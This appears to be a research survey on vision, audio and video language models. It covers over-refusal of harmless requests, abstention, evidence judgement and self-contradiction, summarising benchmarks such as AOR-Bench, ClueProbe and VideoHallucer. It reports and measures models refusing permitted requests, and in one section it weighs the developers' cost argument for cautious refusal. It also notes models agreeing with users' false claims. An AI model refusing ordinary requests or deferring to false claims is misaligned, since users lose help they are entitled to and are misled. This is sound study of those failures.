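Qwen3-VL-2B refused more requests with a blank image than without one, and it was worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Without an image, it refused 90.1% of the harmful requests and 40.0% of the harmless ones. With the blank image, it refused 96.8% and 74.1%. Its refusal threshold c, which is lower when the model refuses more of both, fell from −0.52 to −1.25. Its d′, which is higher when the model separates the two groups better, fell from about 1.5 to 1.2.

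The table shows results for the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models and for Qwen3.8-27B. A positive shift means more refusals.

| Setting | Harmless requests refused, text → with blank image | Harmful requests refused, text → with blank image | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% → 74.1% | 90.1% → 96.8% | +0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 46.9% → 61.3% | 94.0% → 97.6% | +0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.3% → 77.6% | 96.9% → 98.5% | +0.52 |
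| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 50.8% → 27.8% | 97.5% → 93.4% | −0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40.6% → 42.5% | 97.1% → 97.9% | +0.09 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 81.4% → 71.1% | 98.6% → 98.9% | −0.12 (unclear) |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning on | 40.9% → 45.3% | 92.7% → 91.6% | +0.03 (unclear) |
| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning off | 31.5% → 27.8% | 95.4% → 89.6% | −0.26 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning on | 3.5% → 6.2% | 76.8% → 77.4% | +0.15 |

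The blank image clearly changed the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model stricter in ten and looser in seven. Zhang and colleagues could not explain what determines the direction. Ordinary photographs had much the same effect. In 11 of the 15 settings where the researchers could make a clear comparison, neutral text of the same length did not reproduce the effect. InternVL3.5-8B was one of the exceptions, so its shift may come from the longer input.

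The researchers also looked for the cause inside the models. In most of them, the image came after the request, so it could not change how the model processed the words of the request. It could affect only later positions, including the one where the model starts its reply. In Qwen3-VL-8B, adding the image raised refusals from 46 to 82 out of 100 harmless requests. Blocking later positions from drawing on the image reduced refusals to 55.

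A further test used the average change that the image makes to the model's internal state at the last input token. Adding this change to requests without an image raised refusals from 44 to 65 out of 100, while adding a random change of the same size had no clear effect. The visual input itself therefore causes some of this model's over-refusal.

Refusal can depend mainly on the text even if the image also matters, so Zhang and colleagues go too far in saying their results disprove an earlier conclusion by Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues studied ten open models and wrote that refusal depends "primarily on the text query, not the image". In all 22 settings, the difference between harmful and harmless text mattered more than the blank image did. In InternVL3.5-8B without reasoning, for example, refusal rates for harmful and harmless text differed by 64 points, while the image changed either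 rate by at most 6.

The test closest to a video's many frames used four small blank images. The shifts for Qwen3-VL-2B, 4B and 8B were +0.72, +0.56 and +0.46 with four images, compared with +0.74, +0.43 and +0.54 with one image in the same run. The effect therefore did not clearly grow with the number of images, though four blank images are very different from a real video.

### When the model misses the context

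A model can mistake a harmless request for a harmful one if it ignores the situation. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tests this with audio. It combines speech that sounds harmful on its own with background sound that makes it harmless, from settings such as cooking, sport, games and emergencies. The benchmark has 500 basic combinations, which grow to 3,000 with changes in the speaker's gender, emotion and speed. Human raters judged 95.3% of a sample of the combined recordings harmless.

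The 12 audio models refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of the recordings, and Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8%. When Yang and colleagues also described the background in writing, every model's average refusal rate fell. This is good evidence that the models had missed or ignored the background, but it does not show which, because a written description both supplies the information and signals that it matters.

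A model could make the same mistake with video if the sampled frames show a person with a knife but not the melon. The mistaken refusal would then result from missing evidence, as many hallucinations do. This would be easy to test by asking the model to describe the scene first or by telling it what the missing frames show.

### The developers' case for caution

A developer may accept some over-refusal because a model often cannot know what the user intends. Suppose that a request has a probability q of being harmful, that helping with a harmful request costs M, and that refusing a harmless one costs R. Refusing is the better choice when

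qM > (1 − q)R, which means q > R ÷ (R + M).

If helping with harm is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless request, a model should refuse any request that is more than 1% likely to be harmful. That includes a request that is 98% likely to be harmless. At that level of risk, this policy could still be right even though most refusals would be over-refusals.

Shayegani and colleagues describe a request that pairs a picture of a room with a question about where someone could inject drugs without staff noticing. They treat it as harmful, but a manager deciding where to put a camera might ask much the same thing. The picture is innocent and the question doesn't state its purpose, so neither shows whether the request is harmful.

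This argument depends on what an answer would let the user do. Instructions for making a weapon could help someone cause serious harm, so M is large. Naming an object the user can already see in a video helps almost nobody do harm, so M is small and the threshold should be high. The case for caution is therefore weak for most factual questions about videos, even when the scene looks alarming, but it is stronger when the answer would add dangerous knowledge or help the user target someone.

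### Abstention and safety refusal inside the model

Abstentions and safety refusals often begin with the same words. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) studies whether they also share a mechanism, using 900 harmless questions about images that do not contain the answer. It sorts the replies into attempted answers, refusals for lack of evidence, safety refusals, and generic refusals that give no clear reason.

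Without extra instructions, InternVL3-2B refused 13.9% of the questions, InternVL3-8B 26.6% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 34.7%. None of these refusals cited danger or illegality, so the fact that a question could not be answered from the picture was not enough by itself to make these models refuse on safety grounds.

The researchers then added an instruction to refuse unsafe requests and answer harmless ones normally. Safety refusals remained rare, at most 2.4%. But when the instruction came before the question, InternVL3-2B's total refusal rate rose by 13.2 points. Most of the increase came from refusals for lack of evidence, which rose from 8.6% to 16.0%, as one would expect if both kinds of refusal come from a general tendency to decline. The other two models changed much less or not at all. The instruction also asked for a brief explanation, which may have had its own effect.

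Suresh and colleagues also changed the models' internal states directly. For each model, they subtracted the average state before replies that answered a question from the average state before replies that declined one. Adding this difference to the model's state raised refusals in all 21 comparisons, by 1.1 to 15.1 points. At most 1.1% of questions changed from an answer to a safety refusal, and the models still described every picture when asked. The change therefore mostly made the models abstain from answering questions rather than refuse to help in general.

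This suggests that the two behaviours are at least partly separate, but it does not prove it. The questions were all harmless, so the models had little reason to give a safety refusal. Changing the internal state near the end of the input can affect abstention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (Suresh and colleagues) and refusals of risky-sounding requests in Qwen3-VL-8B (the blank-image study). A better test would find a direction for each behaviour in the same model and check whether adding the direction for one behaviour also causes the other.

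A model can also identify a request as harmful and still comply with it. Shayegani and colleagues report that VisionReasoner-7B's written reasoning supported refusing 64.5% of one set of requests, but the model complied with more than 99%.

### Counting refusals

A simple way to count refusals is to search replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This can overstate over-refusal if it includes refusals of unanswerable questions. For InternVL3-8B, counting all of those as over-refusals would give a rate of 26.6%, when the true rate was zero.

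Some replies contain both a refusal and an answer. Phrase-matching would count "I cannot tell what his job is, but he is probably a chef" as a refusal, although it makes a guess. In the unmodified models that Suresh and colleagues tested, mixed replies made up no more than 2.4% without extra instructions. After training to increase abstention, they made up as much as 33.2%. Phrase-matching would therefore be least reliable for judging whether such training has worked.

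The method also misses refusals that do not use the expected words. GPT-4o's 76 empty replies about videos contained no words to match. A model may also refuse by changing the subject, or by giving meaningless coordinates when the user asks it to mark an object in a picture.

A model judge can take the whole reply into account, and in the blank-image study, two judges agreed on 95.3% of 85,927 answers. But the refusal rate still depends on how the categories are defined. In DUAL-Bench, the ideal reply describes the picture and warns about the harmful text without repeating the dangerous details. The human baseline gave this reply every time, yet the benchmark also lists its refusal rate as 100%, so refusal rates there can include good replies. This hardly affects GPT-4.1, which gave the ideal reply in only 0.2% of cases, but good replies could account for most of GPT-5's 2.8% refusal rate.

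### Remedies and their cost

Reasoning before answering is one of the more promising remedies. The table compares five models from the blank-image study on text-only requests, with reasoning off and on.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, off → on | Harmful requests refused, off → on | d′, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 31.5% → 3.5% | 95.4% → 76.8% | 2.16 → 2.54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 81.4% → 40.9% | 98.6% → 92.7% | 1.29 → 1.67 |
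| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.4% → 57.6% | 99.2% → 95.8% | 1.25 → 1.59 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 43.6% → 22.9% | 93.9% → 90.7% | 1.70 → 2.06 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 19.9% → 12.9% | 79.8% → 77.1% | 1.68 → 1.88 |

With reasoning on, all five models refused fewer harmless requests and distinguished them better from harmful ones, but they also refused fewer harmful requests. This last drop was largest in InternVL3.5-8B, which answered almost a quarter of the harmful requests with reasoning on, compared with less than 5% with it off. Zhang and colleagues did not check how dangerous the answers were, so these figures are an upper limit on the added harm.

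Audio models also refused fewer harmless requests when a prompt told them to consider the background and the speaker's intent before deciding. On AOR-Bench, the prompt lowered GPT-Audio's over-refusal rate from 43.0% to 18.0% and Gemini 3's from 31.2% to 5.2%. This is consistent with the models having misread the context, although reasoning may also have made them less likely to refuse in general.

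Prompts that stress safety make models refuse harmless questions more often. Shayegani and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse dangerous or unethical requests and gave it a set of dummy coordinates to use when refusing to mark an object. Its refusals of harmless questions about images rose from 0.0% to 43.7% on one set of 300 and from 1.3% to 10.3% on another. Safety prompts also raised refusals in audio models, in some cases to 100%. Removing such a prompt is an easy remedy, but it removes some protection, because these prompts also made models refuse harmful questions more often.

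The choice of training examples can limit how many harmless requests a model refuses after safety training. When Shayegani and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on a mixture of refusals and harmless requests, the share of harmful questions it refused on one test rose from 78.0% to 92.9%, and the share of harmless MOSSBench requests it refused rose from 15.3% to 24.7%. When they left out the safety examples in question-and-answer form, the model refused slightly more of the harmful questions (95.6%) but far more of the MOSSBench requests (55.0%).

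Before safety training, Lu and colleagues propose teaching a text model to represent harmful requests differently from harmless ones that sound harmful, so that learning to refuse the first group has less effect on the second. They report fewer over-refusals with little loss of safety. Changing internal states in a finished model seems harder to do selectively. When Yang and colleagues tried it in three audio models, over-refusal fell, but the models also refused fewer harmful requests, and the overall balance became worse.

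None of these methods would help if a separate filter had blocked the question, as may have happened with GPT-4o's video refusals. The provider would have to adjust the filter, which could let more harmful requests through.

Developers can also train models to do the harmless part of a task and leave out the dangerous part. Ren and colleagues recommend this for pictures that contain harmful instructions, and it would also suit videos that do. Most models rarely replied this way. GPT-5-Nano had the highest rate among the 18 models, at 12.9%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate was 2.8%.

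## Whether models fail to see the evidence or fail to judge it

A model can make the same false statement because it missed something in the video or because it misjudged how strongly the video supports its answer. Suppose a user asks what the person in the kitchen clip will do with the melon. The clip ends before showing this, but there is a knife on the table, so "probably cut it" would be a good reply. A model that states as a fact that the person cuts the melon may have missed the knife and relied on what people usually do with melons, or it may have seen the knife and treated it as proof.

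The two explanations predict different results when researchers change the video:

| Video | If the model fails to see | If the model sees but misjudges |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Accuracy hardly falls | Accuracy falls sharply, but the model keeps answering |
| Blank or unrelated | The model cannot tell that anything is wrong | The model can tell if asked to check, but answers by default |
| Partly informative | Answers fit the visible clue no better than without the video | Answers fit the clue, but the model states them as facts |

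### Three levels of evidence

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, tested ten models with and without the video, and six of them with blank and unrelated clips as well. Their benchmark, ClueProbe, has 1,721 questions about 598 silent clips of everyday activities, which last 3 to 60 seconds. UVQA and VirtueBench divide questions into answerable and unanswerable ones, but ClueProbe has a level in between:

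- *Answerable* (661 questions): the video shows the answer.
- *Guessable* (429): the answer is not visible, but something in the video narrows it to a few candidates. In one clip only the neck and strings of an instrument are in view, so it could be a guitar, a bass or a ukulele.
- *Unanswerable* (631): nothing visible favours one answer over another, as when someone asks how long a cook will boil some greens.

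The right responses are a definite answer, a hedged guess and an abstention, respectively. Two annotators independently labelled 60 questions and agreed on the level of 57.

The researchers asked every question with two prompts. The plain prompt requests "a brief and direct answer" based only on the video. The three-way prompt allows a direct answer, a guess "with clear uncertainty", or the sentence "Cannot be determined from the video."

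A model judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, first classified each reply as an answer, a guess or an abstention, and then checked its content. "A guitar" and "probably a guitar" therefore get the same mark for content but different marks for response type. With separate marks, the benchmark can distinguish a model that missed the strings from one that saw them but was overconfident.

### Measuring evidence sensitivity

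If a model judges evidence well, its response type should reveal how much evidence there was. Zhang and colleagues measure this with

ES = 100 × I(L; R) ÷ H(L).

H(L) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a question's level L, and I(L; R) is the part of that uncertainty that the response type R removes. Evidence sensitivity (ES) is 0 if a model responds in the same way at every level and 100 if the response type always identifies the level.

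For example, a model might receive 100 questions at each of three levels, abstain on half of the unanswerable ones and answer all the rest. The uncertainty about the level is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. The model abstains on 50 of the 300 questions, so the uncertainty about its response type is 0.650 bits. Once the level is known, an average of 0.333 bits of uncertainty about the response type remains, all of it from the unanswerable questions. Knowing the response type therefore removes 0.650 − 0.333 = 0.317 bits of the uncertainty about the level, which gives an ES of 20.

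A model that answered every answerable question and abstained on all the others would score 58 in this example and 61.6 on ClueProbe, where the levels differ in size. Only a model that also guesses can score higher. But ES does not measure whether the responses are right. A model that abstained on every answerable question and answered all the others would also score 61.6, so ES is meaningful only alongside the shares of correct responses.

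### What the models see

The table shows results for seven of the ten models, including successors of VideoLLaMA 2, InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL. A "fitting guess" is a hedged guess that agrees with the clue. Except in the first column, arrows go from the result with the plain prompt to the result with the three-way prompt.

| Model | Answerable: correct, with → without video (plain prompt) | Guessable: fitting guess | Unanswerable: abstained | ES |
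|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 97.7% → 38.7% | 3.3% → 49.8% | 47.9% → 78.0% | 18.2 → 44.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.7% → 33.7% | 2.1% → 24.3% | 39.4% → 86.2% | 14.1 → 40.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 94.4% → 42.2% | 1.6% → 21.3% | 23.4% → 77.8% | 8.2 → 33.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 88.8% → 23.8% | 1.2% → 28.8% | 26.5% → 75.8% | 9.0 → 34.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.6% → 37.2% | 0.0% → 1.6% | 10.6% → 86.8% | 3.9 → 31.1 |
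| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 88.3% → 33.9% | 0.0% → 1.9% | 3.2% → 87.8% | 1.2 → 26.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 87.9% → 32.7% | 0.0% → 0.9% | 5.0% → 32.6% | 1.6 → 10.8 |

Across all ten models, accuracy on answerable questions was between 83.4% and 97.7% with the video and between 23.8% and 42.2% without it. On the 178 answerable questions that no model got right without the video, accuracy with it was still at least 75.3%, so the models clearly use the video for these clips.

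The researchers also put a candidate answer into the question, such as "Is it an accordion?" LLaVA-Video-7B accepted 98.5% of the correct candidates and 47.5% of the wrong ones. Without the video, it accepted 79.5% of both kinds. The model therefore leans towards "yes" but uses the video to tell correct candidates from wrong ones.

On guessable questions, the content of the models' replies fitted the clue 76.8% of the time on average with the video and 47.6% without it. The models evidently saw many of the clues, though they could often produce a fitting reply from the question's wording alone. With the plain prompt, they gave a fitting reply phrased as a guess only 1.1% of the time, and stated nearly all their other replies to these questions as facts.

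### What they do with partial or missing evidence

The plain prompt asks for "a brief and direct answer", which may discourage hedging, so the low rate of guessing with it is weak evidence of poor judgement. With the three-way prompt, which is a fairer test, most models abstained far more often, but they did so on guessable questions as well as unanswerable ones. VideoLLaMA3-7B abstained on 59.7% of the guessable questions and Qwen3-VL-8B on 51.3%, and each made fitting guesses on less than 2%. GPT-6.1 Terra made fitting guesses on about half, so at least one current model can do this some of the time.

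This prompt is itself biased towards abstaining, since it supplies a sentence for abstaining but none for guessing. Zhang and colleagues therefore added three worked examples for Qwen3-VL-8B, including one guess. Fitting guesses rose only from 1.4% to 9.3%, and abstentions on unanswerable questions fell by 7.6 points. ES did not improve, so the examples made the model more likely to answer without improving its judgement of the evidence.

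Stronger models abstain more often when the input is obviously wrong than when a real clip lacks the evidence to answer the question. With the plain prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra abstained on 73.0% of questions about a blank clip and 58.9% about an unrelated one, but on 40.0% of a sample of unanswerable questions about the real clips. The corresponding figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash were 43.0%, 66.8% and 27.0%. The reasoning model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking abstained on 89.2% of questions with a blank clip but on 26.5% of all the unanswerable questions. A test that blanks the video can therefore make a model look more cautious than it is with real footage.

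The pattern does not hold for the three other open models tested. Qwen3-VL-8B abstained on 2.5% of questions about blank clips and 12.1% of the unanswerable ones. It answered "guitar" when asked what instrument someone was playing, whether it received the right clip, an unrelated clip, a blank clip or no clip. With the three-way prompt, it abstained on 99.5% of the questions about blank clips. It could detect that the evidence was missing, as the second explanation predicts, but rarely abstained by default.

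GPT-6.1 Terra abstained on 47.9% of the unanswerable questions when it had the video but on only 5.2% when it had none. Zhang and colleagues infer that the model abstains because it has looked at a video that lacks the answer, not simply because it lacks evidence.

Gaps in time are particularly hard for open models to notice. With the three-way prompt, seven of the eight abstained less often when the answer lay before or after the clip than when it was out of frame, hidden or too small to make out. InternVL3.5-8B abstained on 56.0% of the unanswerable questions about details too small or blurred to identify, but on 13.6% of those about earlier or later events. Zhang and colleagues point out that a blurred label is still visible in the frames, while an event after the clip doesn't appear in them at all. With the plain prompt, six of the ten models gave cooking times for the greens, from one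 to ten minutes.

### Changing 147 training answers

If the models only lack practice in judging evidence, a small amount of the right training should help. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on 546 new questions, 147 of which were guessable. They left the visual encoder unchanged and trained small additions to the language model.

Two training versions differed only in the target replies to those 147 questions. Conventional refusal tuning used "Cannot be determined from the video." Guess-aware tuning used "Probably X, because C", where C is the visible clue. Another version of guess-aware tuning trained on both prompts instead of only the three-way prompt. The table shows results with the three-way prompt.

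| Qwen3-VL-8B | Answerable: correct | Answerable: abstained | Guessable: fitting guess | Guessable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 89.3% | 2.7% | 1.6% | 51.3% | 86.8% |
| Refusal tuning | 79.9% | 15.7% | 0.0% | 91.6% | 99.2% |
| Guess-aware tuning | 84.4% | 2.1% | 40.4% | 30.8% | 87.3% |
| Guess-aware, both prompts | 88.0% | 1.1% | 50.2% | 17.5% | 80.2% |

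Refusal tuning taught the model to abstain on nearly every guessable question and on many answerable ones. Guess-aware tuning raised the share of fitting guesses from 1.6% to 40.4% without making the model abstain more on answerable questions. The training videos all came from the Charades collection, but the gain was just as large on clips from Ego4D. Since the encoder did not change, its output must already have contained enough information about many of the clues.

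This does not mean that perception was perfect or that the model learned only to judge, because the tuning changed the language model, which also helps interpret the frames. After tuning, accuracy on answerable questions fell by about five points, because the model hedged some answers that the video made clear. In Ego4D clips, it abstained on only 41.3% of unanswerable "why" questions, down from 70.7%. The model therefore seems to have learned partly to guess on a certain kind of question, whether or not the video contains a clue.

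Training with both prompts made guessing less dependent on the exact instruction. With the plain prompt, fitting guesses were 37.9%, compared with 11.7% after training on the three-way prompt alone. But abstentions on blank clips fell from 99.5% before tuning to 63.5%.

The researchers also tested 300 questions from the STAR dataset about what a person will do next. The model tuned only on the three-way prompt guessed on 73.7% of them, while the untuned model mostly abstained. About a third of the tuned model's guesses were right, so it was still not very good at predicting what people do.

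### Evidence of doubt inside the model

A model's internal states can show whether it detects that evidence is missing, even when it answers anyway. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) examines this with simulated physics scenes, such as dice tumbling or balls falling through pegs. Each of its 1,404 pairs has an answerable and an unanswerable case. In half of the pairs, the unanswerable case has a wall that hides the outcome or a video that stops too early to determine it. In the other half, both cases use the same video, and only the question changes.

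The score combines accuracy on answerable cases with the difference between two abstention rates:

score = accuracy × max(0, abstention on unanswerable cases − abstention on answerable cases).

A model with 70% accuracy that abstains on 40% of the unanswerable cases and 5% of the answerable ones scores 0.70 × (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.245. A model that always abstains or never abstains scores zero.

The best of the 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.292. Telling models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient helped a lot. With this instruction, GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort abstained on 57% of the unanswerable cases, up from 9%, and its accuracy on the answerable ones hardly changed. As in ClueProbe, the models could detect many gaps in the evidence but did not report them by default.

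Pramono and colleagues then trained probes on the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B to separate answerable from unanswerable cases. They trained each probe on one type of case and tested it on another, for example on hidden outcomes and then on flawed questions. This makes it harder for a probe to succeed just by detecting a wall. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91, where guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random unanswerable case above a random answerable one. The results were similar for cases where the model had failed to abstain. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported the result from the best layer for each test.

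When the prompt allowed "I don't know", adding the average difference between the two kinds of internal state while the model was answering raised abstention on answerable cases from 11% to 54%. With the standard prompt, it raised abstention only from 0% to 1%. Qwen3-VL-8B therefore has an internal signal that can make it abstain, but almost only when the prompt allows abstention. The effect depended less on the prompt in Gemma 4 E4B, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B did not show this dependence.

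Pramono and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is "expressive, not perceptual". This describes many missed abstentions well but is too strong for errors in general. No model got more than 72% of the answerable cases right with the standard prompt, and Qwen3-VL-8B got 54%. A model that gets the outcome wrong even though the video shows it may well have a perception problem.

### Both failures in one model

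The REVEAL benchmark of Sethuraman and colleagues, which includes the tests of camera movement and partial frames, provides evidence of both failures in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Probes tried to read two kinds of information at successive stages of the model:

| Information | Visual encoder | Language model, layer 9 | Language model, layer 26 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the clip runs forwards or backwards | 73.1% | 67.9% | 53.0% | 50% |
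| Direction of camera movement | 39.3% | 32–37% | 34.2% | 25% |

Camera movement was barely readable at any stage, so training the model to judge evidence better would probably not help. The direction of time was readable at first but almost unreadable in the later layers, where the model forms its answer. Sethuraman and colleagues interpret this as learned expectations overriding the evidence. But the probes in the language model used only the last visual token, so the information may instead have moved to other tokens.

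Other REVEAL tests used questions whose wording suggested an answer. A question might list the steps of a recipe in the usual order and ask which came last, while the video showed them in a different order. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 69.1% of such questions correctly, so it often followed the video instead of the text. When the video was blank, the correct response was to abstain, which it did only 9.3% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 20.4% of the questions correctly and abstained on 15.6% of the blank videos, which suggests that it relied on the wording in both cases.

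For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the researchers also measured how much the probabilities of the next word changed when they replaced the video with random noise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing changes, was 1.98 with neutral questions and 0.10 with questions that suggested an answer. The video therefore had almost no influence on how this model began its replies to leading questions.

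In REVEAL's test of false claims, a user who claims to be a video expert describes something that did not happen and asks whether it is true. People rejected 89.6% of these claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro 78.9% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 29.9%. These results are harder to interpret because there were no matching true claims, so the test cannot distinguish deference to the user from a general habit of saying "yes". The accordion question includes such a control, and LLaVA-Video-7B's results show how much difference it makes.

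### How far the diagnosis extends

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the failures in ClueProbe come "from judgment rather than perception". Their evidence is good for the clips they tested, and using a model as the judge does not seriously weaken it. The judge agreed with a human on the response type of 195 out of 200 replies, including all 49 guesses. It was less reliable on content, agreeing on 88 of 95 replies, and its rule was lenient, accepting any guess that was of the same kind as the reference and fitted the clue. The finding that models rarely hedge is therefore more reliable than the exact share of replies that fitted the clues.

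The choice of clips limits the conclusion more. ClueProbe's clips are silent, so it cannot show whether a model judges sound correctly. They are also short, so a modest number of frames covers most of what happens. In a long video, the model must first find the relevant moment, and Gong and colleagues found that systems often chose the wrong span.

Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that guess-aware tuning improved, is poor at finding the relevant part of a video. *Temporal Weight Surgery* (2026) reports that in long videos, the spans it chose overlapped the true ones by only about 10%, measured as the time they share divided by the total time they cover. Forty percent of its spans ended within the first 2% of the video. Better judgement could make such a model report that it had not found the answer, but could not help it find the answer.

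Systems can also answer wrongly after finding the relevant part of a video. *Temporal Tree of Thought* (2026) sorts 815 errors on LVBench, a benchmark with videos that average more than an hour. In 42.9% of them, the system never retrieved the relevant part, and in 57.1% it did but still answered wrongly. Some of the second group may be failures of perception, since the retrieved frames did not always distinguish the right answer from the others. Similarly, *Agentic Very Long Video Understanding* (2026) reports that accuracy levelled off at 68.7% even when the system was given the correct moments.

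A model may also point to the right moment but base its answer on something else. *EvaOmni* (2026), a benchmark that includes sound, reports that 47.8% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's correct answers came with evidence that failed the benchmark's location test. When the location was right, 12.2% of the answers were wrong.

In *When Does Temporal Grounding Help Video Reasoning?*, Shu, De Min and colleagues (2026) deleted parts of videos to test whether a model's answers depend on the evidence it points to. On four older benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept about 90% of its correct answers after they removed the stretch that supposedly contained the evidence. Those benchmarks therefore cannot show whether a model used the evidence it pointed to.

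For a stricter test, Shu and colleagues inserted short clips into 725 longer, unrelated videos and asked questions that only the inserted clips could answer. To measure how much a model depended on the span it had pointed to, they compared the drop in its confidence when they deleted that span with the drop when they deleted a random span of the same length. Nine of the ten models trained to locate evidence before answering depended less on their chosen spans than the models they were built from did. Open-o3-Video, for example, was more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built from (66.8% compared with 57.2%), but its dependence score was less than half as high. When the researchers supplied the correct spans, models with low dependence gained little accuracy.

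Applying ClueProbe's three levels to hour-long videos would help separate these failures. Researchers could ask each question once with the frames the model selects and once with the correct span. If a model stated guesses as facts only when it selected the frames itself, the search would be the main problem. If it also did so with the correct span, the diagnosis from short clips would hold for long videos.

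## What contradictions between related answers show

Each contradiction contains at least one wrong answer, so a model that contradicts itself on a share c of question pairs gets at least c/2 of its answers wrong. The reason for these errors is harder to establish. There are three main explanations for a model that denies that anyone cuts the melon and then counts four pieces, or denies a cat and then names its breed, as in Yoon and colleagues' example:

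- *No stable representation*: the model never worked out what happened, so each answer follows from whatever its training makes likely for that question.
- *Wording*: the model has the information, but the phrasing of a question can pull the answer away from it.
- *A "yes" habit*: the model tends to agree with whatever a question proposes.

They predict different patterns of answers:

| Test | No stable representation | Wording | "Yes" habit |
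|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, video changed | Answer does not reliably follow the video | Answer follows the video if the question is neutral | Answer stays "yes" |
| Same video, two incompatible claims | Errors in both directions | Errors where the phrasing suggests the wrong answer | "Yes" to both |
| Multiple choice instead of yes/no | Contradictions remain | Contradictions depend on the phrasing | Contradictions mostly disappear |

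Testing all this requires changing the video and the question separately. *CCTVBench* (2026), a benchmark of traffic videos, combines two videos with two mutually exclusive claims. One claim is true of the first video only, and the other is false of both, so the correct answers are one "yes" and three "no". A model that always answers "no" gets three of the four right but gets zero on the strictest score. *No Place to Hide* (2026) also scores pairs with the same video and pairs with the same question. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 15 models tested.

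Models also often contradict themselves on multiple-choice questions, where a habit of answering "yes" cannot explain the contradiction. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) describes a test of 1,350 questions in which playing the video backwards makes a different listed option correct, such as "closes" instead of "opens". Qwen3-VL-4B gave the same answer for both versions of the video 46.1% of the time and got both right only 25.3% of the time. For InternVL3.5-4B, the figures were 46.4% and 29.7%.

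The choice of encoder affected how often the models repeated an answer. Of two models with 2 billion parameters, both trained on captions and questions, the one using V-JEPA, an encoder trained on video, repeated its answer 40.1% of the time, compared with 49.4% for the one using the image encoder SigLIP. This supports the view that many contradictions come from a missing representation of movement, though 40% is still high.

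There is also evidence that wording affects answers. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) gave a Qwen model frames from 47 clips, all of which visibly showed the event in question. The model confirmed the event in 15 clips when it had to answer concisely and in 26 when it had to give a rationale. The frames were the same, so the request for a rationale changed the answers. It may have helped the model use the visual evidence, or only made it more likely to say yes. Testing clips without the event would distinguish these explanations. Question format also mattered in VidHalluc, where most models did much better on multiple-choice questions than on yes/no questions.

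### VideoHallucer's paired questions

Most research on contradictions uses yes/no questions in pairs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *VideoHallucer*, collected 948 videos and 1,800 questions. Each pair has a basic question, to which the answer is "yes", and a hallucinated question, which adds or changes something so that the answer is "no". There are 200 pairs for each of five types:

- objects and the relations between them
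- the order, position and length of events
- details such as counts and on-screen text
- claims that are true of the world but not supported by the video
- claims that are false of the world as well

The last two types share their basic questions, so the 1,000 pairs need only 1,800 questions. For the fourth type, the researchers cut the final step from instructional videos and asked about that step. A model may answer "yes" because the recipe normally includes that step, even though the video never shows it.

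Wang and colleagues count a pair of answers as correct only if both are right, because they did not want models to get better at rejecting false claims by getting worse at basic questions. A model that answers "yes" to everything, or "no" to everything, gets 50% when answers are scored separately but zero when they are scored in pairs.

Video-ChatGPT, an early open model, answered 92.8% of basic questions and 10.4% of hallucinated ones correctly, and got both questions right in 6.4% of pairs. On the same three measures, GPT-4o scored 75.1%, 74.2% and 53.3%, and people scored 90%, 88.8% and 85%. The table row labelled "Video-LLaMA2" (90.9%, 12.7% and 10%) cites the paper on the older 2023 model, Video-LLaMA.

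Wang and colleagues also measured each model's bias towards "yes" or "no" directly. They took the share of questions to which the model said "yes" and subtracted the share whose right answer is "yes". The difference was 40 percentage points for Video-ChatGPT and −2 for GPT-4o. It was −24 for VideoChat2, which they describe as leaning towards "no". But a model that leans towards "no" should get most hallucinated questions right, because the right answer to them is "no", and VideoChat2 got 25.8% right. Many of its replies were probably neither a clear "yes" nor a clear "no".

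### What the paired scores imply

Gong and colleagues ran VideoHallucer again in 2026 on newer systems. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 74.58% of basic questions and 68.83% of hallucinated ones right. If errors on the two were independent, it would get

0.7458 × 0.6883 = 0.513

or 51.3% of pairs right. The reported figure is 49.58%. A low paired score therefore does not by itself show that a model is unusually incoherent, because two moderately good scores already produce it.

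If every reply was "yes" or "no", the three scores can also be used to calculate how often a model said "yes" to both questions or "no" to both. A model that said "yes" to both got only the basic question right, which happened in 74.58 − 49.58 = 25.0% of pairs. The table shows the same calculations for all five systems.

| System | Basic | Hallucinated | Both, if independent | Both, reported | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
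|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 76.4% | 64.3% | 49.1% | 46.6% | 29.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.6% | 68.8% | 51.3% | 49.6% | 25.0% | 19.3% |
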